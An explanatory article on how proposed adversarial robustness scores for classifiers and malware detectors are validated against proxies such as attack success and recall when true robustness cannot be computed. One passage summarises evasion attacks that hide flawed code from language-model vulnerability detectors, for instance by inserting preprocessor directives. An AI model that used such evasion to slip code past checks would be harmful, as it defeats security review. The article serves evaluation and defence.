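# Validating a new adversarial robustness score when true robustness cannot be measured

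## What is adversarial robustness, and why is its true value usually unknown?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it to compare models and to judge defences, especially for uses such as malware detection, where attackers have a strong incentive to fool the model. A robustness score is a number meant to rate or rank models by this property. Anyone who proposes a new score has to show that it tracks true robustness, which is difficult because nobody knows the true value for most models.

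### Inputs altered on purpose

The simplest setting is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a picture, and returns one of several classes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small to see could alter a neural network's prediction on an image, and named such inputs "adversarial examples". A common example uses a picture of a panda. In the version in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network labels the picture correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to a human. Ordinary noise rarely does this, so somebody has to search for the change. That is why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

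The size of a change to an image is usually measured with a norm. The change, δ, has one number per pixel. Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker shifts only two pixels, by 3 and 4 units, the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 4. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

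*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives the usual ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is one step of an 8-bit colour channel. Measuring robustness this way assumes that the right answer stays the same within the budget, which limits how large ε can be. Risse and colleagues found two German traffic signs of different classes only 0.07 apart in ℓ∞, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.3, which is common for handwritten digits, would be too large for traffic signs.

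### The quantities

For an input x with correct label y, the minimum adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err:

r*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }

If the model already gets x wrong, r* is 0. (Some authors measure from the model's own prediction instead of the correct label, and then r* is positive even for an input the model gets wrong.)

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of n test inputs that stay correctly classified under every change within the budget:

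RA(ε) = (number of inputs with r*(x) > ε) / n

At ε = 0 this is clean accuracy, the ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Attack success rate, or ASR, is a more modest quantity. An attack is a search procedure that takes x and returns an altered input x′, and ASR records how often one particular attack wins:

ASR(ε) = (number of inputs with f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) / n

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by all inputs in this way. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 image classifiers, excluded misclassified images before the attack began. The two methods can give different ASRs. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and an attack breaks 450 of those, the ASR is 50% over the 900 inputs, but 55% over all 1,000, counting the 100 existing errors as successes.

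Detectors, which flag positives such as malicious files, usually come with a recall figure:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A detector that catches 180 of 200 malicious files has a recall of 0.9. If an attacker rewrites the files and the detector then catches only 120, its recall on the attacked files is 0.6. Like ASR, recall on attacked files depends on the attack as much as on the model.

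### Attacks bound r* from above, proofs from below

If an attack fools the model with a change of size 0.05, then r* is definitely at most 0.05. But a failed attack at that size doesn't show that r* is larger, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example within that distance.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack can miss. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. With the same ε, 60.1% of the images that a network called ViT-B/16 classified correctly survived ten steps of PGD, but only 8.4% survived 200 steps. For another network, DINO ViT-S/16, the survival rate fell by just 2.0 percentage points. Across 42 networks, the ten-step survival rate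 was essentially no help in predicting which networks' survival rates would fall sharply with more steps.

Bounding r* from below takes a certificate, a proof that no change up to some radius alters a correct prediction. Verifiers typically produce one by computing ranges guaranteed to contain the network's outputs. Putting the two sides together:

certified radius ≤ r*(x) ≤ distance found by an attack

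Proofs can also fail to settle whether a network is robust. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe "incomplete" verifiers, which never certify a false property but return "unknown" when their ranges are too loose. An "unknown" is not evidence of weakness, just as a failed attack is not evidence of strength. Mistaking a failed attack for strength is the more dangerous error. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that a security guarantee requires a lower bound on robustness, while attacks supply only an upper bound.

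On a small enough network, the lower and upper bounds on r* can be brought together. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. For one test point, their program placed r* between 0.025 and 0.05 in ℓ∞, and repeated halving could narrow the interval further. For another point, proving that no adversarial input existed within 0.1 took about four hours (14,560 seconds).

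### Why nobody can simply compute r*

Those 300 units were rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function that standard methods handle quickly, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

Katz and colleagues argued that no general shortcut is likely, by a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause at once. The network takes the variables as inputs, 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes each negation as 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ it computes

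1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A final unit adds up the clauses. With n clauses, some input drives the output to n exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT. That makes verification NP-complete: a polynomial-time method, one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, would prove P = NP, which most experts think false.

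Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the printed proof fails for some of these. With every input at 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, and the extra unit that Katz and colleagues add to exclude such inputs does not exclude 0.5. The conclusion still holds, because other constructions avoid the problem. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) uses four ReLUs per clause and proves that the network's maximum over all inputs between 0 and 1 is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so values in between cannot raise the maximum. Deciding whether the output can cross a threshold is already a robustness question, because the inputs between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the centre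 point, and the output can cross the threshold exactly when r* at the centre is within 0.5.

Even approximating r* is hard in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate r* in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that proving a property for every input is coNP-complete (deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete), even for networks only four units wide.

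NP-hard does not mean "must take exponential time". The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT does need exponential time, fell in October 2026, when an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time Aaronson (2026) gives as roughly exp(n/√log n). That is still far from polynomial, and the results above do not depend on the hypothesis. (A corollary by Weng and colleagues, which put a floor under the running time of any such approximation, did depend on it and has lost its support.)

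Hardness results are about worst-case networks. Soltanalian shows that adding small random noise to every weight does not make the problem easy for all of them, but says the theorem does not show that the problem is hard for typical trained networks. Typical networks also present practical obstacles. Complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can become enormous. Memory is also a limit. By Vorobyov and Ilyushin's figures, the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 GB before the verifier has computed anything.

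### Robust on which input, at which ε?

Even if r* were known for every input, the question "how robust is this model?" would have several answers. For one input, the answer is r*(x), or whether r*(x) exceeds ε. This varies considerably between inputs. Of the five points that Katz and colleagues tested on one aircraft network, two had adversarial examples within 0.05 and three had none within 0.1. For a data set, the answer is an average, such as robust accuracy or the mean of r*.

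The worst case over all possible inputs cannot be used to rank classifiers by robustness. Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, observe that any classifier on continuous inputs that gives more than one answer must have a boundary where its answer changes, and that a tiny perturbation can change the class of an input next to that boundary. Every such classifier therefore fails for every perturbation size ε. The worst case over a finite test set is informative, but it depends on a single input.

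These quantities can disagree. Take two imaginary models and five inputs, with r* in units of 1/255:

| | r* on the five inputs | RA at ε = 2 | RA at ε = 4 | Mean r* | Smallest r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 80% | 20% | 3.4 | 2 |
| Model B | 1, 1, 6, 7, 9 | 60% | 60% | 4.8 | 1 |

Model A is more robust at ε = 2 and on the worst input, while Model B is more robust at ε = 4 and on the mean. The table contains no measurement error, so the rankings differ only because they use different definitions of robustness.

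The ranking of trained networks can also reverse as the budget changes. Risse and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 classifiers under PGD in ℓ∞. At 1/255, a network trained on attacked images had an estimated robust accuracy of 62%, against 57% for one trained with a "robust loss". At 4/255 the order had reversed, 32% against 43%, and at 8/255 it was 8% against 27%. Testing a few more budgets does not solve the problem in general. They proved that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there exist a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every budget in one set and loses at every budget in the other. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already proposed plotting robustness as a function of ε, which shows where the ranking changes. Yet of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 reported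 a single budget.

Changing the norm can also change which of two models ranks as more robust. For a two-class linear model that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the exact distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ2 norm of w (for ℓ2 changes) or by the sum of the absolute values of its entries (for ℓ∞ changes). Suppose that, on the same input, one model has w = (1, 0) and outputs 1, while another has w = (1, 1) and outputs 1.6. Their ℓ2 distances are 1 and 1.13, so the second model looks more robust on that input, but their ℓ∞ distances are 1 and 0.8, which reverses the ranking. A "true ranking" is therefore defined only for a stated norm, budget and set of data.

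### Checking an estimate against an estimate

The true robustness r*, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a model's prediction, is usually unknown, so a new score has to be tested against a substitute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on r* without running an attack. The paper compared CLEVER with the sizes of the perturbations that strong attacks found, which are upper bounds on r*. The true value could be anywhere below those sizes, and CLEVER doesn't guarantee a minimum because, in Goodfellow's words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

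The attacks also need checking, again without knowing r*. Cinà and colleagues graded 102 of them with a benchmark called AttackBench, which scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that any attack in the pool had achieved at each ε. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one code library and 26% in another. A robustness score that disagreed with the weaker version might well be more accurate than that version, but the comparison alone could not show which was right.

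## How do authors check a new robustness score, and what kind of evidence is each check?

Psychologists face a similar problem with anxiety, which they cannot observe directly, so they have to support any new test of it with indirect evidence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to do this when no available criterion fully captures the quality of interest. Unlike anxiety, robustness has an exact definition, r*, but nobody can compute r* for most networks. Researchers who propose robustness scores therefore rely on the same kinds of evidence.

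### Five kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is agreement with a trusted criterion. For a network small enough to verify, such as the aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues, the criterion can be r* itself. For larger networks, authors usually use the results of an attack instead. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychologist checks whether counting the dots on a test card is a sign of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots.

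Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that the methods should have as little as possible in common, since agreement between very similar methods shows only reliability. In one data set they examined, sharing a method mattered far more than sharing a trait. Schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. A shared method can also produce agreement between measures of robustness. PGD and CLEVER both use a network's gradients (the rates at which its outputs change with the input), so misleading gradients can affect both.

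Discriminant evidence is a low correlation with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic failure is a test of "social intelligence", three parts of which correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a general mental test. For a robustness score, the obvious alternative to rule out is clean accuracy. (Psychologists still use this framework: Marsh et al. presented an extended version in a paper accepted in October 2025.)

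A score should also separate groups that are known to differ. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes towards the church, which Thurstone and Chave tested by comparing churchgoers with non-churchgoers. If the two groups had scored the same, that would have been strong evidence against the scale. The difference between them is much weaker evidence that the scale ranks individual churchgoers correctly. For robustness, the usual groups are ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, which have learned from attacked images.

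Finally, a score may predict later outcomes, such as which defences will survive attacks not yet invented. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, mention defensive distillation, a 2015 defence that did well against the attacks of its day but failed against a new one in 2016. If a score had rated it poorly in 2015, the 2016 attack would have strongly supported that score. The checks below are all concurrent, meaning the authors ran the score and the attacks at about the same time.

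### Ranking models against an attack

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, built a score from a network's confidence. A generative model, which produces new images resembling real ones, draws 500 images of known classes. The network under test gives every class k a value f_k between 0 and 1. For an image of class c, the local score is

g = √(π/2) × max(f_c − max_{k≠c} f_k, 0)

and GREAT Score is the average of g. A misclassified image counts as 0. The margin can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed √(π/2), or about 1.253. The method needs one pass through the network per image, which made it roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, a widely used combination of strong attacks.

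The proxy was the robust accuracy that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had obtained with AutoAttack. Li and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. For 17 CIFAR-10 networks and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they reported ρ = 0.66 (the published scores give 0.62). When they ran AutoAttack on the generated images, ρ was only 0.37, even though the score and the attack now used the same images.

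For five networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, ρ was 0.8. (One caption in the paper gives 0.9, but the published scores yield 0.8.) A random ordering of five networks reaches 0.8 or higher one time in 15. RobustBench also had no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues compared their ℓ2 score with an ℓ∞ ranking. Rankings can differ between norms.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measured how quickly a network's output probabilities can change. If p_k is the probability of class k and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, the Fisher information matrix is

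F(x) = Σ_k p_k (∇ log p_k)(∇ log p_k)ᵀ

A small input change δ shifts the output distribution by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of F(x), written ‖F(x)‖, therefore gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. Zhang and colleagues average ‖F(x)‖ over the test inputs to get R_norm, which is lower for more robust models, and average 1/‖F(x)‖ to get R_spec, which is higher for them.

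They ranked four CIFAR-10 networks and compared the results with the success rates of PGD and of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. R_spec put the four in the same order as CW, a match that a random ordering would produce one time in 24. R_norm's order differed only in rating ViT-B-16 as more robust than ResNet18. Calculated from the published values, ρ between R_norm and the attacks is 0.8 for CW and 0.4 for PGD. Two versions of the score and two attacks give four chances to find a good match.

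The paper also derives a theoretical robustness ranking of the four networks from their designs. VGG16 is second least robust in that ranking, but it was the most robust on every measure in the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks for 20 steps in these experiments. They acknowledge that the aim was to test correlation and diagnostic ability, "not to provide absolute robustness rankings under the strongest possible attacks", and say that the score captures relative trends. But Huang and colleagues found that extra steps of PGD can hurt one network far more than another, so a stronger attack can change the order of the networks as well as their absolute robustness values.

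R_norm has a version for networks whose gradients are hidden, but its values may be unreliable. For ResNet18 on medical images, the ordinary version gave 5.95 and the hidden-gradient version gave 0.0056, a ratio of about 1,060. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the values were 0.73 and 0.0032, a ratio of about 230. The hidden-gradient version tries random directions, and a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost never close to the worst one. Both versions ranked the same data set as harder.

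GREAT Score and the Fisher scores both depend on how confident a network is, and confidence can change while r* stays the same. For example, a classifier with one input x between 0 and 1 could give class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−c(x − 0.5))), where c is positive. The test points are x = 0 from class 0 and x = 1 from class 1. A larger c makes the classifier more confident on both points, but the boundary stays at 0.5, so r* is always 0.5.

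| | r* | GREAT Score | R_norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| c = 20 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.018 |

Both scores rate the steeper classifier as much more robust. The example also contradicts a theorem in *GREAT Score* that the score is a certified lower bound on the average r* over generated images, because the score exceeds r* in both rows. The proof takes a limit on how fast the average margin changes when the generator's random input shifts and applies it to changes in the image, where it need not hold. Li and colleagues found that their scores for the CIFAR-10 networks were below the average distances that CW needed, but those distances are upper bounds on r*, so the scores could still exceed r*.

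### Ranking inputs within one model

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, asked the narrower question of whether a network's own outputs can show which inputs are easy to attack. Their score is the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits (the raw class values that the network converts to probabilities). They call a network "margin-consistent" if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller logit margin is closer to the decision boundary. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some cut-off on the logit margin perfectly separates robust inputs from vulnerable ones.

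They used the distance found by FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example, as a proxy for the distance to the boundary, with no limit on the search distance. They ran FAB on 10,000 test images for each of 32 adversarially trained networks and computed Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 for 30 of the networks. Ignoring ties, the two measures agree on 64% of pairs when τ is 0.28 and on 92.5% when it is 0.85.

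Ngnawé and colleagues also checked the proxy. For each network, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and, by FAB's estimate, more than 8/255 from the boundary, then compared it with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This agreement is reassuring about FAB, although AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

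The two networks with low τ (0.28 and 0.43) were trained with methods that try to directly enlarge the distance to the boundary. A score can therefore work well for most training methods and fail for a new one.

These correlations do not show that logit margins can rank networks. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles every logit margin but changes neither τ nor r*. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that the strength of the correlation did not depend on a network's robust accuracy.

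### Separating networks that are known to differ

*NCCR* (Shi, 2025) introduces the neuron coverage change rate, which can be computed without an attack. The procedure records every neuron's output for an image, adds a little random noise to the image, and measures how far the outputs move in the ℓ2 norm. Less movement is supposed to mean more robustness. On each of two data sets, Shi compared a network with ordinary training to two networks with different forms of adversarial training. The ordinary network had clearly higher NCCR values on both.

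This is little more than known-groups evidence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0% for the ordinary network and 47.19% and 47.32% for the other two, so the only large difference was between the ordinary network and the two trained for robustness. The groups also differed in their resistance to random noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random noise cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 99.17% to 85.32%, but the network with the best result under PGD still scored 97.70%. NCCR may therefore be measuring resistance to random noise. According to Olivier and Raj, earlier work by Robey and colleagues found that robustness to most random changes is largely uncorrelated with robustness to the worst change.

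NCCR also depends on the scale of the neurons' activations. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change any prediction, so r* stays the same. But the same change to the input now changes the activations between those layers ten times as much.

Comparing known groups is a useful check only if the groups really differ in robustness. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet18 with one adversarially trained using CW. R_norm fell by 65.55%, close to the 68.39% fall in CW's success rate. PGD's success rate fell by only 12.67%, and PGD still broke the trained network on 86.67% of images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to training with one attack and testing with another. But robustness concerns the worst change within the budget, so PGD, which succeeded more often on the trained network, gives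 the better estimate. R_norm instead tracked CW, which missed most of that network's weaknesses.

Olivier and Raj's score, adversarial sparsity, estimates how rare adversarial examples are around an input. For ℓ2 changes, the procedure draws a random direction and runs PGD inside a cone around it, looking for an adversarial example of size ε. It narrows the cone after a success and widens it after a failure, until it finds roughly the smallest angle that works. Sparsity is the average angle over 100 directions, so a larger value means that adversarial examples are rarer. For ℓ∞ changes, the procedure randomly moves every colour value up or down by ε, then counts how many of these choices PGD must be free to reverse to find an adversarial example. The score excludes inputs that the attack can't break at all.

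In ℓ2, an undefended network had an average angle of 0.180 radians, compared with 0.515 to 0.590 for 11 adversarially trained networks. In ℓ∞, the figures were 56.8 colour values for the undefended network and 202 to 277 for the adversarially trained ones. But among the adversarially trained networks, Olivier and Raj describe sparsity and robust accuracy as "not well correlated". The correlation calculated from their published values is ρ = 0.22 for ℓ2 and −0.78 for ℓ∞. They suggest that better training protects the easiest inputs first, so the inputs that remain vulnerable have many adversarial examples around them.

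The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks, depends heavily on whether the undefended network is included. For ℓ∞, it is −0.76 across the 11 trained networks and +0.65 when the undefended one is added. For ℓ2, it rises from 0.19 to 0.94. A single very weak model can thus make a score appear to track differences among strong models.

The main checks of the five scores compare as follows.

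| Score | What it computes | Proxy or comparison | Models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score | Average confidence margin on generated images | AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench | 17 (CIFAR-10), 5 (ImageNet) | ρ = 0.66, or 0.90 after calibration (CIFAR-10); ρ = 0.8 (ImageNet) |
| Fisher-information score | Sensitivity of output probabilities in the worst direction | Success rates of CW and PGD | 4 (CIFAR-10) | R_spec gives the same order as CW |
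| Margin consistency | Gap between the two largest logits | Distance found by FAB | 32, each tested separately | τ from 0.28 to 0.85 across inputs |
| Adversarial sparsity | Size of the region an attack must search | Robust accuracy; defended against undefended networks | 11 defended and 1 undefended per norm | Separates the groups; "not well correlated" among defended networks |
| NCCR | Movement of neuron outputs under random noise | Adversarially trained against ordinary networks | 3 per data set | Higher for the ordinary network |

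### Calibration on the models that serve as the test

The highest coefficient in the table, ρ = 0.90, comes from a calibrated version of GREAT Score. Li and colleagues adjusted the "temperature" of the output layer, a number that controls how confident the network's outputs look. They tried about 200,000 values, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001, and kept the one that brought GREAT Score's ranking of the 17 networks closest to their ranking by the average distance CW needed on the generated images. This raised ρ with the RobustBench ranking from 0.66 to 0.90, and with AutoAttack on the generated images from 0.37 to 0.69.

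They also compared four designs for the output layer, each with a tuned temperature. None of the designs changes which class ranks first, so the networks' predictions and r* values stay the same. But ρ with RobustBench was −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90 across the four designs. Softmax, the usual way to turn logits into probabilities, gave −0.50. Li and colleagues also used softmax, with no reported tuning, and got 0.8 on ImageNet.

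Li and colleagues used the same 17 networks for fitting and testing, and describe no separate set of networks. They did use different measures and images for the two steps, fitting the temperature to CW distances on generated images and testing the result against AutoAttack accuracy on real ones. But in the published values, the two measures rank the networks similarly (ρ = 0.75), so fitting to one helps with the other. The choice of output layer is a bigger concern. The published comparison of the four designs lists only their correlations with RobustBench and AutoAttack, which are the quantities in the final test. The calibrated score also agrees better with RobustBench (0.90) than with the CW distances, its stated target (about 0.77). That could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the RobustBench results had guided the choice of design.

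The calibrated score may largely reflect clean accuracy. As the temperature falls towards 0, the margin on every correctly classified image approaches 1, and GREAT Score approaches 1.253 times clean accuracy on the generated images. The top nine networks have calibrated scores between 1.199 and 1.216, close to that limit, and misclassifying about seven more of the 500 images would be enough to move a network from the top of that range to the bottom.

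Olivier and Raj list clean accuracies for eight of the same 17 networks. On those eight, clean accuracy and calibrated GREAT Score both have ρ = 0.90 with the RobustBench ranking. Eight networks are too few to show that the two are equivalent, but the result leaves open whether calibration made GREAT Score a better measure of robustness or of clean accuracy.

A held-out check would fix both the output layer and the temperature before looking at the test networks. Leaving out one network at a time would be too lenient, because the 17 networks come from only nine research groups, and one group produced six of them. A better check would leave out a whole group, choose the output layer and temperature using the other eight, score all 17 networks with those settings, and count how often the left-out networks are ranked correctly against the others. Repeating this for each group would use all the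 data. Scores should be compared only within a round, because scores at different temperatures are not on the same scale.

The images should also be new, and authors should report how well clean accuracy and the uncalibrated score do on the same task. Testing on networks published after the settings were fixed would be even better, because it would provide some predictive evidence.

Ngnawé and colleagues partly separated fitting from testing. For the two classifiers that were exceptions, they trained a small extra network on 5,000 training-set images to predict the FAB distances. This raised τ on the test set from 0.28 to 0.57 for one classifier and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The test images were new to the extra network, but the classifiers were the same two, so the improvement might not carry over to other classifiers.

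### Does a score have to match its proxy?

Li and colleagues argue that it does not. GREAT Score measures margins and AutoAttack measures accuracy at a fixed budget, so they call the two "complementary" and say that the results need not match perfectly. They add that AutoAttack's own rankings change somewhat with the budget and the images used. Its rankings at ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.7 correlate at 0.95, and its rankings on real and generated images correlate at 0.73.

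The principle is sound, because the average r* and the robust accuracy at one budget can rank the same models differently. The figures support it less well, because the correlation of 0.95 between budgets is far above 0.66 or 0.37, so the choice of budget explains little of the disagreement. The 0.73 is partly due to the small sample. With 500 images, an accuracy of about 87% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and 13 of the 17 networks were within 6 points of one another.

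Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a new measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People first accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They came to trust it over touch because different observers got the same readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature, and a theory of heat explained why the mercury expanded. GREAT Score would need independent successes of this kind before a disagreement with AutoAttack could count as evidence against AutoAttack.

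The defence also undermines the original check, because if a high correlation confirms the score and a low one shows that it is complementary, no result can count against it. Authors can avoid this by stating in advance how much agreement they expect and why. Even then, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, authors cannot tell from a disappointing correlation whether the fault lies in the new test, the old one or the idea of what both measure.

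## What does a change in recall measure, and what does it miss?

Recall change is a detector's recall on clean items minus its recall on attacked ones. Malware writers want detectors to miss their programs, so recall change measures the failure that worries defenders most. It can also be used where r* is awkward to define. There is no obvious norm for the size of a change to a computer program, but we can count how many rewritten programs a detector still catches. This makes recall change a natural proxy to check a detector's robustness score against.

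Accuracy is a worse measure than recall here because it mixes malicious and harmless items. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) reports average results for several attacks on network intrusion detectors. In one family of detectors, accuracy on the CICIDS data set fell by only 9.5 percentage points, although 85% of the malicious traffic passed as normal. On a task with several classes from the Bot-IoT data set, accuracy fell by 55 points, but only 1.9% of the malicious traffic passed as normal. In such a task, mistaking one type of attack for another lowers accuracy even though the attack is still flagged as malicious.

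### How recall change relates to attack success rate

Suppose a test set has N malicious items and the detector finds D of them before the attack. The attack hides L of those D items, but also happens to expose G items that the detector had missed. Then

recall change = D/N − (D − L + G)/N = (L − G)/N

relative recall drop = (L − G)/D

ASR on the detected items = L/D

If the attack creates no new detections, G is 0 and the relative drop equals the ASR. The recall change is then the clean recall multiplied by the ASR, so it cannot exceed the clean recall.

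*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) uses this relationship. It tests language models that detect security flaws in C and C++ code, and it attacks only the flawed functions that a model has flagged, so G is 0 by design. Out of 5,000 flawed functions, Llama3.1-8B found 1,552 and CodeAstra found 3,454. One attack, which inserts preprocessor directives, hid 99.03% of Llama's detections and 42.59% of CodeAstra's. Multiplying these rates by each model's clean recall gives recall changes of 0.31 and 0.29. The two models therefore look about equally robust by recall change, even though the attack hid more than twice as large a share of Llama's detections.

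An attack success rate (ASR) computed over all attacked items, like the one in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), equals 1 minus recall under attack.

### A detector that flags everything

Take three imaginary detectors and 1,000 malicious items, and assume that the attack exposes nothing new.

| | Found before attack | Found under attack | Recall change | Relative drop | Recall under attack |
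|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 950 | 700 | 0.25 | 26.3% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 600 | 550 | 0.05 | 8.3% | 0.55 |
| Model C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Recall change and relative drop both rank the models C, B, A from best to worst, but recall under attack ranks them C, A, B. Anyone who chose B over A for its smaller drop would miss 150 more malicious items under attack and 350 more without an attack. The two measures of the drop can also disagree. A fourth model that found 100 items without an attack and 60 under attack would have a recall change of 0.04, which is smaller than B's, but a relative drop of 40%, the largest of the four.

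Model C is useless because it flags every item, yet it ranks first in every column. That ranking is correct for malicious items, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has no decision boundary, and no change to a malicious item can make it err. But Model C gets every harmless item wrong without any attack, so r* is 0 for all of them, and a test on malicious items alone leaves them out.

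Ratio scores have the same weakness. In *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) scored image classifiers by dividing accuracy on altered images by accuracy on clean ones. They pointed out that an untrained model that answers at random would get a perfect 1, because its accuracy is equally poor on both. They therefore compared scores only between models with similar clean accuracy. The relative recall drop is 1 minus the same ratio, calculated with recall, so it needs the same precaution. Two detectors with the same recall can still raise very different numbers of false alarms, so matching them on recall alone is not enough.

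Some real detectors come close to Model C. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion*, GPT-5-mini looked the most robust to attacks prepared on another model. It lost 44% of its detections to at least one of five attacks, while the other models tested this way lost 87% to 99%. But GPT-5-mini also flagged 54.4% of harmless functions. CodeAstra flagged 70% of harmless functions and 69% of flawed ones, so it did no better than random flagging even without an attack.

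### The decision threshold

Most detectors give each item a score s(x), such as an estimated probability that it is malicious, and flag the item if its score reaches a threshold t. An attack that changes the score to s(x′) hides the item only if

s(x) ≥ t > s(x′)

Recall change therefore depends on how many malicious items score just above t, as well as on how far the attack can push scores down. It is 0 for any detector when t is the lowest possible score, because the detector then flags every item, as Model C does. It is also 0 when t is above the highest possible score, because the detector then flags nothing.

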